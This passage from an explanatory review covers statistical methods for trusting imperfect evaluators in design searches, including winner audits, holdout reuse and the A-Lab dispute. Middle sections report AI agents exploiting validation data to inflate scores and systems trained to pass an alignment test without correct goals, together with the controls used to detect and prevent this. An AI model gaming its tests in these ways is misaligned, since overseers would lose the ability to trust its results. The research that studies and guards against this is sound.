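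The team may declare a design the best only when its L is above the U of every other design. If the intervals are right, this verdict must be right, because the chosen design is worth at least its L and every other design is worth at most its U. For the same reason, the best design cannot be ruled out if the intervals are right.

A bad evaluator can waste checks, but it can't raise the chance of a wrong verdict above δ, even though it chooses which designs to check and when. It is as if the noise in every possible check had been written down before the campaign began, with one list for each design. The evaluator affects how far down each list the team reads, but it can't change the entries. The intervals are wide enough to allow for all the lists at once, so the guarantee holds even if someone who knew every true value built the evaluator to mislead the team.

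The proof assumes independent measurement noise with zero mean and light tails, and it doesn't cover a check that measures the wrong property. The intervals are also wide. With 10,000 designs and a 5% chance of error, a single check has a margin of 5.2σ. With 100 checks for 10,000 variants, the enzyme team could certify that a variant clears its threshold, but not that it is the best.

### An evaluator that confirms itself

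Ma and Zhao give an example of what can go wrong when predictions count as measurements. They use it to defend the rule, which may seem too strict because a good evaluator's predictions do contain information.

Suppose design A is worth 0 and design B is worth 10, but the evaluator predicts 10 for A and 0 for B. In each round, the team records one prediction for each design as if it were a measurement. The averages stay at 10 and 0, while the margins shrink as entries accumulate. Once the margin falls below 5, A's lower limit is above B's upper limit, so the team always certifies A, even though it has run no real checks.

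A few real checks might not help. If the team measured each design once and recorded 99 predictions for it, the averages over all 100 values would be 9.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

A team can still use predictions in a verdict if it corrects them using errors it has measured on real designs, as Fannjiang and Park's method for choosing search settings does. The mistake is to give an uncorrected prediction the same weight as a measurement.

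Ma and Zhao also tested the rule on a task where they knew every true value, choosing among 1,152 settings for training a model on diabetes data. At each stage, the search recommended the best setting it had checked so far, so every recommendation rested on a real measurement even when the evaluator was poor. With an evaluator trained on representative settings, the search reached the target quality after 94 checks, compared with 204 for random choice. With an evaluator trained only on the worse half of the settings, it was less efficient than random choice until about check 320 of 340.

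When the biased evaluator's choice of setting went unchecked, the predicted value was 0.43 but the actual value was 0.34. This overestimate was 22% of the full range of values, and the chosen setting fell short of the best one by 38% of that range.

This test supports the practical advice more than the formal guarantee, because the searches made simple recommendations without the intervals used in the proof. They also checked up to 30% of all the settings, which few design teams could do.

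### The A-Lab dispute

Keeping predictions out of the verdict is harder when software has to interpret the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. The paper reported that the lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help.

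The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes calculated crystal structures nobody is known to have made. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, then measured each product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on the crystal's structure. The pattern was a real measurement, but software analyzed it to determine whether the synthesis had produced the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried another recipe.

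The software used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that refinement is hard to automate because the standard measure of fit can be good for a wrong model and poor for a correct one. Expert crystallographers therefore look at the plotted patterns before accepting a result.

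Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 claimed materials and concluded that none was new. Of the 36 that the A-Lab had classified as full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

| Problem | Materials affected |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
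| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms | 24 |
| Already listed in a database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common problem involved atomic order. In an ordered crystal, two metals such as magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains no crystals with this kind of disorder, so an ordered version of a well-known disordered material can appear new when checked against it.

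For example, the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra diffraction peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, from a long-studied family. They also found that five compounds containing lead very likely matched materials described in the 1980s.

They argue that anyone claiming a new material has to test whether known materials could explain the pattern equally well. Looking only for a match with the target is a milder form of self-confirmation, because the prediction determines which explanation gets tested. Their own fits are also limited because they reconstructed the data from published plots, and they don't claim the fits are definitive.

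Gerbrand Ceder, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, had replied to an earlier online critique in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he provided extra data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

The journal has since published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "new" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this re-analysis. The correction also removes a compound that was in the training data by mistake. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates the correction to 2026 and gives the amended result as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

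The correction therefore withdraws the broad novelty claim but defends most of the syntheses. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as success, since a product can have the intended composition without the predicted atomic order. The very poor fits are harder to explain this way, because they cast doubt on what the samples contained. Both sides settled on using human judgement to interpret the patterns.

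More recent work at the A-Lab includes that step from the start. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes 1,035 samples made there, of which 1,000 were usable. Software identified the materials, then human experts checked each result and redid the refinement by hand when they disagreed with the software.

### How reused checks wear out

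Real measurements are noisy, so the highest of many measurements tends to be too high, just as the highest evaluator score does. A team that chooses a design by its measurement has to measure it again to find out how good it is.

The same problem affects a *holdout*, a set of measured examples that a team sets aside to test its models. The first test is fair, but its result influences the next model, which the team then tests on the same examples. After many rounds, the models may fit the quirks of the holdout.

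Suppose a holdout contains 100 enzyme variants, half of them good. The team tests 101 classifiers that guess at random, reverses the guesses of those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote. The vote will be right on about 79% of the holdout but only 50% of new variants. This happens even though every measurement in the holdout is correct, and the team needed only to know whether each classifier scored above or below 50%.

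Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that a team can limit this damage by restricting how much information passes from the holdout to the search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version of their result. Suppose the final model must come from a list of M possible models, fixed before anyone uses the holdout. If the holdout has *n* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's error rate on it is within

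√(ln(2M/δ)/2*n*)

of the model's true error rate. A yes-or-no answer can at most double M, so it adds little to the margin, whereas a detailed score can reveal much more.

Bertran and colleagues apply this with a "ladder", a mechanism that reports only whether each new model beats the best so far, so the search can depend only on when the improvements occurred. With 50 models, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement. For a holdout of 5,000 examples, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With only 100 examples, the margins would be about 17 and 33 points, so the ladder would give a small laboratory project little assurance.

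Machine-learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are usually short combinations of familiar choices, which leave little room to fit the quirks of a holdout set. They tested this with AI research agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another summarised the first agent's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result using only that summary and the training data.

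The 32-token summaries mostly preserved performance. In one case, a language model with about 30 non-standard choices kept its performance with a 16-token summary but lost some of it with an eight-token summary. Agents that received only the ladder's yes-or-no answers did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

These experiments are better evidence than the formal bound, which is loose for prompts of this length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a holdout set of 5,000 examples, the bound has a margin of about 20 points for a 32-token summary. It also applies only to the reproduced model, not the original. The explanation may be less reassuring for enzymes or molecules, because a few words can specify a standard training method but usually can't specify an unfamiliar sequence of mutations.

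Fresh checks avoid the problem but use up some of the few real checks available. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) considers AI systems that repeatedly replace themselves with higher-scoring successors. It proposes safeguards that include limiting the total chance of a wrong replacement over the whole run, making fresh comparisons of the old and new systems, and allowing for differences between the tests and real use.

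### Discarding candidates or training against the test

A test can also lose its value if the proposer learns to pass it. In one example from discussions of AI alignment, a team has many ideas for training an AI system, but only 10% of them produce a system with the intended goals. The team has a test that 90% of good systems pass and 90% of bad systems fail.

Suppose the team trains systems using randomly chosen ideas and discards any that fail. Out of 100 systems, ten are good. Nine of those pass, and so do nine of the 90 bad ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%. On average, the team has to train between five and six systems to get one that passes.

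Now suppose the team makes passing the test part of the training objective. The example assumes that every bad system that fails is very similar to a bad system that passes, so training may make the small change needed to pass without correcting the system's goals. If all 100 systems end up passing, a pass is no evidence of quality, and the chance that a system is good remains 10%.

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% figure depends on what training changes. Training against the test could also improve the systems. If it raised the share of good systems to 60%, the team would do better than if it had discarded failures, even if every system then passed, making the test useless.

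The calculation for discarding also assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. If the ideas share a flaw, repeated failures are a reason to doubt the next system that passes, as with retries on a hard programming task.

Most real searches fall between random retries and direct training. When a team studies each failure before choosing its next idea, the test guides what gets proposed, even if the result never enters a training objective. For example, an enzyme team might edit its variants after every failed toxicity test. That team can use one test during the search and keep a different one for the final candidates, as long as the second test's results never guide later proposals.

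### Enforcing the separation

When an AI agent runs the search, telling it to leave the final test alone may not be enough. Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where that score improved, it was more than 10% better than the score on separate data the agents couldn't see. Fresh agents then tried to reproduce the improvements from short summaries. This test caught every case of exploitation, because those gains disappeared, but it also flagged 9% of the honest results.

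In the main experiments, the validation examples were not in the agent's workspace. The agent could submit a model to a separate evaluation program, which returned only the permitted score or yes-or-no answer.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to coding agents that improve the software around other AI agents. The coding agent can read training examples and detailed records of earlier runs, but VeRO blocks access to the final test data. File permissions prevent the agent from changing the tests, the correct answers or the evaluation code. VeRO also saves every version of the program, so researchers can trace each change and rerun any version.

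The coding agent also has to request each evaluation through a tool that counts the requests and rejects any over the budget, which was eight in the main comparison. The researchers then generally selected the version with the best validation score. Ursekar and colleagues report that agents without these controls could contaminate the evaluation or exceed their budget.

These controls limit what the agent can see and change, but they don't remove chance from the scores. The agents' answers vary from run to run, and the main comparison didn't measure how much this affected the score of a given version. Ursekar and colleagues recommend evaluating each version several times in future work. The people running the project can also turn the hidden test into a reused holdout if they look at the final test results and start another search to improve them.

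## Measuring how often the evaluator's winners fail

A team that wants to use winners without checking every one needs to know how often they fail. It can use some of its real checks for an audit, but auditing the wrong designs can make an unreliable evaluator look safe. Suppose a design fails if the evaluator's prediction exceeds the true value by more than a tolerance the team set in advance, such as five degrees for the temperature an enzyme can withstand.

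### Why a random sample misleads

The search picks the candidate with the highest score, so its winners can fail at a different rate from candidates overall. An audit that checks a random sample of candidates and counts the failures only estimates *p*, the share of all candidates that fail.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 fails. As with the scoring bug described earlier, a pool of 1,000 independent candidates then has a 63% chance of containing at least one failing design. If failing designs get the highest scores, one of them wins. For any evaluator,

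P(winner fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

because a failing design can't win unless it is in the pool. Ma and Zhao show that the failure rate reaches this bound when every failing design outscores every sound one, as happens with a loophole that earns a top score. The rate can also be zero. If the evaluator overrates only poor designs, and not by enough to bring them to the top of the list, none of them ever wins.

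A random audit that finds no failures therefore guarantees very little about the winner. If 300 random checks turn up no failures, the team can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 1%. But if *p* is 1%, the winner of a pool of 100 could fail 63% of the time. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for a pool that size, the team would have to show that *p* is below about one in 10,000, which takes around 30,000 random checks with no failures.

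A random audit can also lead us to reject a safe evaluator. Ma and Zhao trained a cautious model that overrated 4.8% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. By the formula, up to 99% of its winners could fail at a width of 100, but the measured failure rate was zero.

### The winner audit

Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the search itself:

1. Fix the evaluator, the proposer, the search width N and the tolerance.
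2. Draw a fresh pool of N candidates and score them all.
3. Check only the winner, and record whether it fails.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds chosen in advance.
5. Calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures.

Each round is an independent trial of whether the evaluator's winner fails, so the audit doesn't require assumptions about where the evaluator's errors lie. A round uses one real check and N evaluator scores.

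The number of rounds follows from a short calculation. If winners fail at a rate *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* rounds is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Getting the limit down to 1% therefore takes about 300 rounds with no failures. One failure in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and a team that expects one failure needs 473 rounds to stay below 1%. The team has to choose the number of rounds beforehand, because adding rounds after a failure until the limit looks acceptable gives a bad evaluator extra chances to pass.

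With its 100 checks, the enzyme team could at best show an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. It also has only one pool of 10,000 variants, and 100 rounds with pools that size would take a million variants. It could split its variants into 100 pools of 100, but the checks would then measure how often the top scorer of 100 fails, not the top scorer of 10,000. They would still find good variants. Under the distributions in the worked example, about 24 of the 100 winners would be good, compared with 27 of the 100 highest-scored variants overall.

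An evolutionary search is harder to audit because each candidate depends on earlier scores. Each round must therefore be a complete run from the same starting point, and 300 such runs may take more resources than the 300 checks.

### Tests on three small tasks

Ma and Zhao compared an audit with R² on the 432 evaluators described earlier. The three tasks were to choose among 1,152 settings for one kind of prediction model, 576 settings for another, and 15,625 neural networks. For each task they trained six kinds of evaluator on three amounts of data, with four random seeds. They did this once with representative training data and once with data from only the worse half of the candidates.

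The audit in this comparison measured ranking instead of over-prediction. Each round checked the winner of a pool and one fresh random candidate, and recorded whether the random candidate was better by more than the tolerance. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the true value lost by taking the evaluator's winner from a pool of 100, with the sign set so that 1 is perfect agreement.

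| Task | Training data | Audit, very many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,152 settings | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 576 settings | Representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 576 settings | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 15,625 networks | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 15,625 networks | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

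The column for very many rounds is weak evidence, because an audit that long nearly measures the outcome itself, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The 120-round column is the fairer test, and the audit still beat R² in every row there. But at two checks per round, the audit used 240 checks, while the evaluators had trained on between 40 and 400.

Ma and Zhao trained two linear models in the same way on the 576-setting task. The models had nearly equal failure rates in random audits, 24.7% and 25.2%, but in searches of width 1,000, one model's winners failed 0% of the time and the other's failed 100% of the time. With representative data, ten linear models on the 1,152-setting task all had random failure rates between 28% and 33%. At a width of 1,000, however, four had winners that failed more than 97% of the time, and five had winners that failed less than 1% of the time. A team therefore has to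 audit the particular model it will use.

The small size of these tasks exaggerates the contrast. Ma and Zhao drew each pool at random with repeats, so a pool of 1,000 drawn from 576 settings contains the setting the evaluator scores highest 82% of the time. Nearly every search then returns one of the same few settings, and the failure rate is close to 0% or 100% depending on whether the evaluator scores those settings too high. A proposer that can generate millions of different molecules would probably give less extreme results. Ma and Zhao have released software for running audits, but the code and data behind their experiments were not public when they posted the preprint, so other researchers can't yet reproduce the figures.

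Passing an over-prediction audit means that winners are usually about as good as their scores indicate, but they may still be much worse than the best designs in their pools. Showing that they are close to the best takes many more checks. For pools of 100, Ma and Zhao's ranking audit needs at least 5,990 checks to guarantee that the winner is within the tolerance of the pool's best at least 90% of the time. They prove that, in general, the number of checks any audit needs must grow in proportion to the pool size divided by the permitted failure rate (here 10%).

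### When an audit lapses

An audit applies to one evaluator, one proposer and one search width. Retraining the evaluator changes which designs it overrates, so a different design may win. Changing the proposer changes which designs are in the pool. Even retraining the evaluator on the audit's own results produces a new evaluator that nobody has audited. A new audit can't rely on the evaluator's predictions, for the same reason that a final verdict can't.

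In a wide search, a small change in the proposer can greatly raise the winner's failure rate. Suppose an audit finds no failures at a width of 100, and the proposer then learns a loophole that it uses in 1% of its designs. If those designs get the top score, the winner's failure rate rises from near zero to 63%.

Ma and Zhao tested renewal with an audit that sets a floor under the winner's true value. The audit checks 120 winners, sorts their measured values and takes the 12th lowest as the floor. With 95% confidence, later winners of the same search fall below this floor at most 20% of the time. If the checks are noisy, lowering the floor by about 2.4 times the scale of the noise keeps this rate to at most 25%.

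Ma and Zhao trained 12 evaluators to predict how accurately neural networks classify one collection of images. The audited floors failed between 3% and 10% of the time. They then changed the goal to accuracy on two other image collections and repeated the audit for each. All 24 renewed floors held, failing between 6% and 13% of the time, and each renewal took 120 checks, as many as the original audit.

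In a further test they changed the proposer by mixing in networks from a weak third of the collection. The old floors became less reliable gradually. They first broke the 20% limit when about a fifth of the proposer's probability had moved to the weak networks, and when about two fifths had moved, the worst floor failed 27% of the time. All 48 renewed floors stayed within the limit. This was a mild test, because weak networks rarely win a search. A proposer that drifts towards designs the evaluator overrates would do far more damage, as the loophole example shows, so the slow decline in this test does not justify continuing to use an old audit.

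### One audit for every search width

A team can't infer how often winners would fail at a width of 1,000 from a winner audit at a width of 100. Extrapolating from several small widths is also unreliable. Fitas measured the average correctness of AI-written programs at every width from 1 to 8, then calculated which values at width 100 were consistent with those averages. For the smaller model, anything from 19% to 99% was possible, and the true figure was 72%. Most error patterns that would produce the extremes may be unusual, but measurements at small widths can't rule them out.

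His solution is to record where each checked design falls in the ranking of scores. Let *u* be a design's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and *f*(*u*) the share of designs at that percentile that are right. The winner of *n* independent candidates has a percentile of at most *u* with probability *uⁿ*, so the share of winners that are right is

∫ *n* *u*^(*n* − 1) *f*(*u*) d*u*.

Only *f* in this formula needs checks, and it is the same for every width. A team can therefore check designs from across the ranking once and reweight the results for each value of *n*.

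Random checks are a poor way to estimate *f* because only 5% of them fall in the top 5% of scores, where more than 99% of the winners of pools of 100 come from. Fitas instead samples each percentile in proportion to its greatest importance at any width the team might use. For widths up to 100, this places about 46% of the checks in the top 5% and spreads the rest over lower scores, which matter for narrower searches.

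Fitas proves that with T checks and M scored candidates, the best achievable mean squared error, in the worst case, is of the order of

(1 + log N)/T + N/M.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of checks needed therefore grows only with log N, while the number of candidates needed grows with N. Each large increase in width adds another band of rare, high scores, and a limited number of checks can show how reliable that band is. But the team can't see an error confined to the top 1/N of designs until it has drawn about N candidates. Choosing each check based on earlier results doesn't remove either requirement.

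His formulas give the following numbers for a typical error of at most five percentage points at every width:

| Widths covered | Random checks needed | Checks with Fitas's sampling | Candidates to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 5,025 | 269 | 10,000 |
| 1 to 10,000 | About 500,000 | About 440 | 1 million |

A winner audit gives the same accuracy at one width with 100 checks, so it is still the better choice for a team that has already chosen a width. Fitas's audit is worthwhile when the team wants to compare several widths. He also provides error margins that hold for all the widths at once, so the team can pick one after seeing the results.

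On 82 held-out programming tasks, Fitas simulated audits of 500 checks and recorded the largest error at any width from 1 to 100. Compared with random checks, his sampling cut the 95th percentile of this error from 14.3 to 6.0 percentage points (58%) for the smaller model's programs and from 7.9 to 4.8 (40%) for the larger model's. A simpler rule, which put 80% of its checks in the top 5% of scores and spread the rest at random, achieved most of this reduction, with 95th percentiles of 7.7 and 5.7 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking more high-scoring designs.

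The method assumes independent candidates, an unchanging evaluator and known score percentiles. Fitas tested it on existing collections of programs and didn't measure savings in a live project. He offers a simpler version for teams that don't know the percentiles. The team draws candidates one at a time and checks each one that scores higher than all earlier ones. The *n*th candidate has a 1/*n* probability of being checked, so a sequence of 100 takes 5.2 checks on average and reveals the winner's quality at every width up to 100. Repeating this with fresh sequences audits all those widths, though this version was less precise in his simulations.

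### Combining checks with scores to estimate an average

A team may want to know an average, such as the mean activity of all 10,000 enzyme variants. The evaluator's average score may be biased, and the average of 100 random checks has a wide margin of error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by subtracting the evaluator's average over-prediction on the checked designs from its average score over the whole pool. Fannjiang and Park's method for choosing search settings makes the same correction.

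This estimate is right on average even if the evaluator is badly biased. For *n* checks and N scored designs, its 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(Var(error)/*n* + Var(score)/N).

Checks alone give a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 1.96 √(Var(value)/*n*). When N is much larger than *n*, combining the checks with the evaluator's scores narrows the interval only if the evaluator's errors vary less than the true values do. The subtraction removes any constant bias, but erratic errors can make the combined estimate less precise than checks alone.

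To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply every score by a weight λ, which they estimate from the data. If the scores carry no information, λ falls to about zero and the method relies on the checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. The table applies both versions to the worked example, where true values have a standard deviation of 1, with 100 checks and 10,000 scores:

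| Standard deviation of the evaluator's errors | Checks alone | Original method | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.20 | ±0.10 | ±0.09 |
| 1 | ±0.20 | ±0.20 | ±0.14 |
| 2 | ±0.20 | ±0.39 | ±0.18 |

With the best λ, 100 checks are worth about 200 with the evaluator in the middle row and about 125 with the one in the bottom row. The smaller gain may not justify the extra work. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a cut-off for the version without λ. When scores cost almost nothing, a team should ignore them if their mean squared error is about as large as the variance of the true values. For better evaluators, the paper shows that a team can save money by more often checking the designs the evaluator is least sure about, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling. This requires a good estimate of the evaluator's uncertainty,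 which a new project may not have.

The checked designs also have to represent the whole pool. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, used housing-price data to test what happens when this and other conditions fail. Reusing the evaluator's training data as the checks made the error margins too narrow. When a value itself affected whether it was missing, every method gave biased answers, even the one that used only real measurements. A team that has checked only its favourite designs therefore can't use those checks to estimate the pool's average.

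The team can also use prediction-powered inference to audit winners, by generating thousands of them, scoring them all and checking a random sample to estimate their average true value. But the evaluator helps less here, because winners all have high scores. In the worked example, scores account for half the variation in true value among random designs but only about 16% among the winners of pools of 100. Combined with the scores, a hundred checks on those winners would give an estimate as precise as about 118 checks alone, compared with 200 for random designs.

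## Dividing a limited budget of checks

Each check used to audit the evaluator leaves one fewer for finding designs, so a team needs to decide early what its checks are for. A check can supply training data for the evaluator, find a good new design, help measure how often the evaluator's top-rated designs fail, or confirm the design the team plans to use. One check can sometimes do two of these jobs, since a top-rated design checked in an audit may also be a good one. But each job calls for checking different designs, and how a team divides its checks limits what it can claim at the end.

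### Two ways to spend 100 checks

Suppose the enzyme team uses the screen described earlier, which passes 575 of the 10,000 variants. About 14% of those 575 are good. In one plan, the team checks 80 of the 575 and finds about 11 good ones. It then uses its last 20 checks to measure the best five again, four times each, because the highest of 80 noisy measurements is usually too high. This lets the team name a variant that clears the threshold and give a fair estimate of its activity, but it can't say how often an unchecked future winner would fail.

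In the other plan, the team trains its evaluator on 40 random variants, divides the rest into 60 pools of 166 and checks the winner of each pool. If no winner falls short of its score by more than the tolerance, the team can be 95% confident that winners of such pools fail less than about 5% of the time. Three failures would raise that limit to about 12%. The limit applies to designs that nobody has made yet, but only if the evaluator, proposer and search width stay the same. The team could also use the best of the 60 checked winners, but it would have no checks left to confirm that variant's activity.

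The first plan suits a team that needs one enzyme. The second is worth considering only for a team that will run the same search many times.

### Bayesian optimisation

Neither plan says which design to check next as results come in. Bayesian optimisation makes that choice one check at a time:

1. Check a few designs spread across the range of possibilities.
2. Fit a statistical model that gives every unchecked design a predicted value and an uncertainty. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs have similar values.
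3. Use an *acquisition rule* to calculate how useful it would be to check each design.
4. Check the design that the rule rates highest, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

One common acquisition rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that one enzyme variant will withstand 80 °C, with a standard deviation of 2, and another 76 °C, with a standard deviation of 10. Adding one standard deviation gives 82 and 86, so the team checks the second variant. The cautious evaluators described earlier subtract the uncertainty, which gives 78 and 66 and favours the first. Adding the uncertainty makes sense when a check will follow, because an uncertain design may turn out to be excellent and at worst wastes one check. Without a check, the uncertainty is only a risk, so it makes sense to subtract it.

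Another rule, *expected improvement*, calculates how far a design is likely to beat the best value found so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the prediction is μ, its standard deviation is σ and the best value so far is *b*, the expected improvement is

(μ − *b*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ.

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. With a best value of 82 °C, the first variant has an expected improvement of 0.17 degrees and the second 1.7 degrees.

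These calculations are reliable only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Bayesian optimisation can work without an imperfect evaluator, but a team that feeds such an evaluator's scores into the model as if they were real measurements assumes that the scores' errors average zero. Wu (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, warns that a Gaussian process fitted to an AI judge's scores can precisely estimate the wrong objective.

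### Mixing cheap and expensive tests

Multi-fidelity methods use tests that require different amounts of resources and treat them as different kinds of evidence. In successive halving, the team gives every design a short test, drops the worse half, and gives the rest a longer test. This assumes that the short test ranks designs in roughly the same order as the longer one. This assumption failed for one epoch of training on two of the three image collections described earlier.

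As Ma and Zhao point out, multi-fidelity methods generally assume a limit on the quick test's error, and related methods assume that the team knows the test's bias or its correlation with the truth. Suppose a team assumes that a quick heat test is never wrong by more than 5 °C, and the best variant checked so far withstands 70 °C. Under that assumption, a variant that scores 60 °C on the quick test can withstand 65 °C at most, so the team can drop it without a full check. But if the test actually underrates one family of enzymes by 15 °C, the team may throw away its best variants and never find out. An audit measures the error instead of assuming a limit, but it uses up full checks.

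Alharbi, Dahleh and Zardini, in *Monotone Co-Design with Adaptive Optimistic Sampling*, use the same reasoning for systems with several competing goals, such as cost and reliability. For each unchecked design, their method uses the results so far to calculate the most it could provide and the least it could cost. It discards any design that, even in this best case, would miss the target or fail to improve on the designs already found. These limits can come from known structure, such as a cap on how much a small change to a design can alter its cost. Alharbi and colleagues prove that, if the limits are valid, the method never discards a design that would have improved the results. A learned evaluator's score provides such a limit only if someone can show how wrong the score can be.

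### What a guarantee costs

Ma and Zhao measured how a budget should be split between training an evaluator and auditing it. They built artificial design problems with 12,000 candidates whose true values were known. They wanted a guarantee that, at least 90% of the time, the winner of a pool of 100 would have a true value no more than 5% of the full range below that of the pool's best candidate.

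On a problem with eight variables, six of them irrelevant, the method that reached this guarantee with the fewest checks used 600 training checks on random candidates and 6,742 audit checks. Training instead on the candidates that the evaluator currently predicted to be best required 1,800 training checks. Checking only predicted winners gave the evaluator a lot of data on a few regions and little on the others, where it could still overrate a candidate. In a simpler problem, this strategy sometimes got stuck on a deceptive region, and the guarantee weakened as training data accumulated.

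Tripling the training checks raised the total number of checks by only 16%, because most of them go to the audit. The audit needs the minimum of 5,990 checks mentioned earlier, however good the evaluator is. A team that can't run that many has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as a lower bound on the winner's true value, which took only about 250 audit checks. On a third problem, with several nearly equal peaks, no budget was enough for the full guarantee. This failure was partly due to the audit itself, which counts how often a fresh random candidate beats a pool's winner. That can happen often even when the evaluator is perfect.

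Checking predicted winners was the best strategy for a different task, correcting errors in an otherwise accurate evaluator. Ma and Zhao inflated some of a set of perfect predictions, then corrected them one check at a time. Starting with the highest predictions restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, while random corrections had not restored it after 6,400. A team with a generally sound evaluator should therefore look for errors at the top of its ranking, and a team that is still training one should spread its checks more widely. Both results come from artificial problems with three repetitions each, so the exact numbers may not carry over to enzymes.

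The benefit of all this training and auditing depends on how many designs the team needs. On the collection of 15,625 neural networks, Ma and Zhao looked for networks in the top 1%. Random choice takes 100 checks on average to find one. When an evaluator picked the winner from each pool of 100, about a quarter of the winners were in the top 1%, so finding one took about four checks, a 25-fold saving. But the evaluator also needed 200 training checks and 120 audit checks:

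| Top-1% designs wanted | Checks per design, all costs included | Saving over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | None (over three times the cost) |
| 25 | 17 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23-fold |

Random choice is a weak baseline. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation or successive halving could close part of the gap without an audit. The team in this example also checks every winner before counting it as a success, so it would know which designs were good even without the audit.

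Proving that a design is close to the best takes far more checks than recommending one. On the task with 1,152 settings, Ma and Zhao's search made its recommendations within 340 checks. Certifying that the chosen setting fell short of the best by no more than 5% of the range took an average of 480,555 checks, and all ten certificates were correct. Most of those checks were needed because Ma and Zhao added noise to every measurement in the certificate test, and the noise was more than twice as large as the tolerance. With 8.4% of the settings that close to the best, the method had to measure each setting about 400 times on average. Without noise, checking all 1,152 settings once would have shown whether the chosen setting was close enough.

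### Checking only the uncertain cases

A team can run a real check only when the evaluator seems unsure, instead of fixing the split in advance. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verify Less, Evolve More* with AI agents that propose changes to machine-learning programs. The real check is to train the changed program and see whether it beats the old one. They trained two language models, called "critics", on about 26,500 such results to predict whether a change would improve a program, make no difference or make it worse. The critics were right 61% and 63% of the time, compared with 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

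The critic then helped train the proposer. It judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, that verdict became the proposer's reward. Otherwise, the idea got a real check. About 36% of ideas needed one. Each training step used 256 ideas, so a budget of 10,000 checks lasted about 110 steps instead of 40. The resulting proposers also did better on a separate benchmark with real scores, averaging 25.2 instead of 19.6 for the smaller model and 24.6 instead of 19.3 for the larger.

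This saves only checks, because the critic had to produce more than 4,000 judgements per training step. Disagreement among the critic's judgements was also an imperfect warning of error. On Bai and colleagues' test set, sending about 30% of ideas to a real check caught about 70% of the critic's errors. In the other 30% of errors, the critic's judgements mostly agreed with each other. A proposer trained on those judgements can learn to produce more ideas that the critic consistently misjudges, so the real scores on the separate benchmark are the important evidence.

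Bai and colleagues also used the critic to choose which of 16 ideas to check, with 30 real checks per task. The average score rose from 38.8 without screening to 41.5 with the smaller critic and 41.4 with the larger, so the larger critic's better accuracy gave it no advantage in the search.

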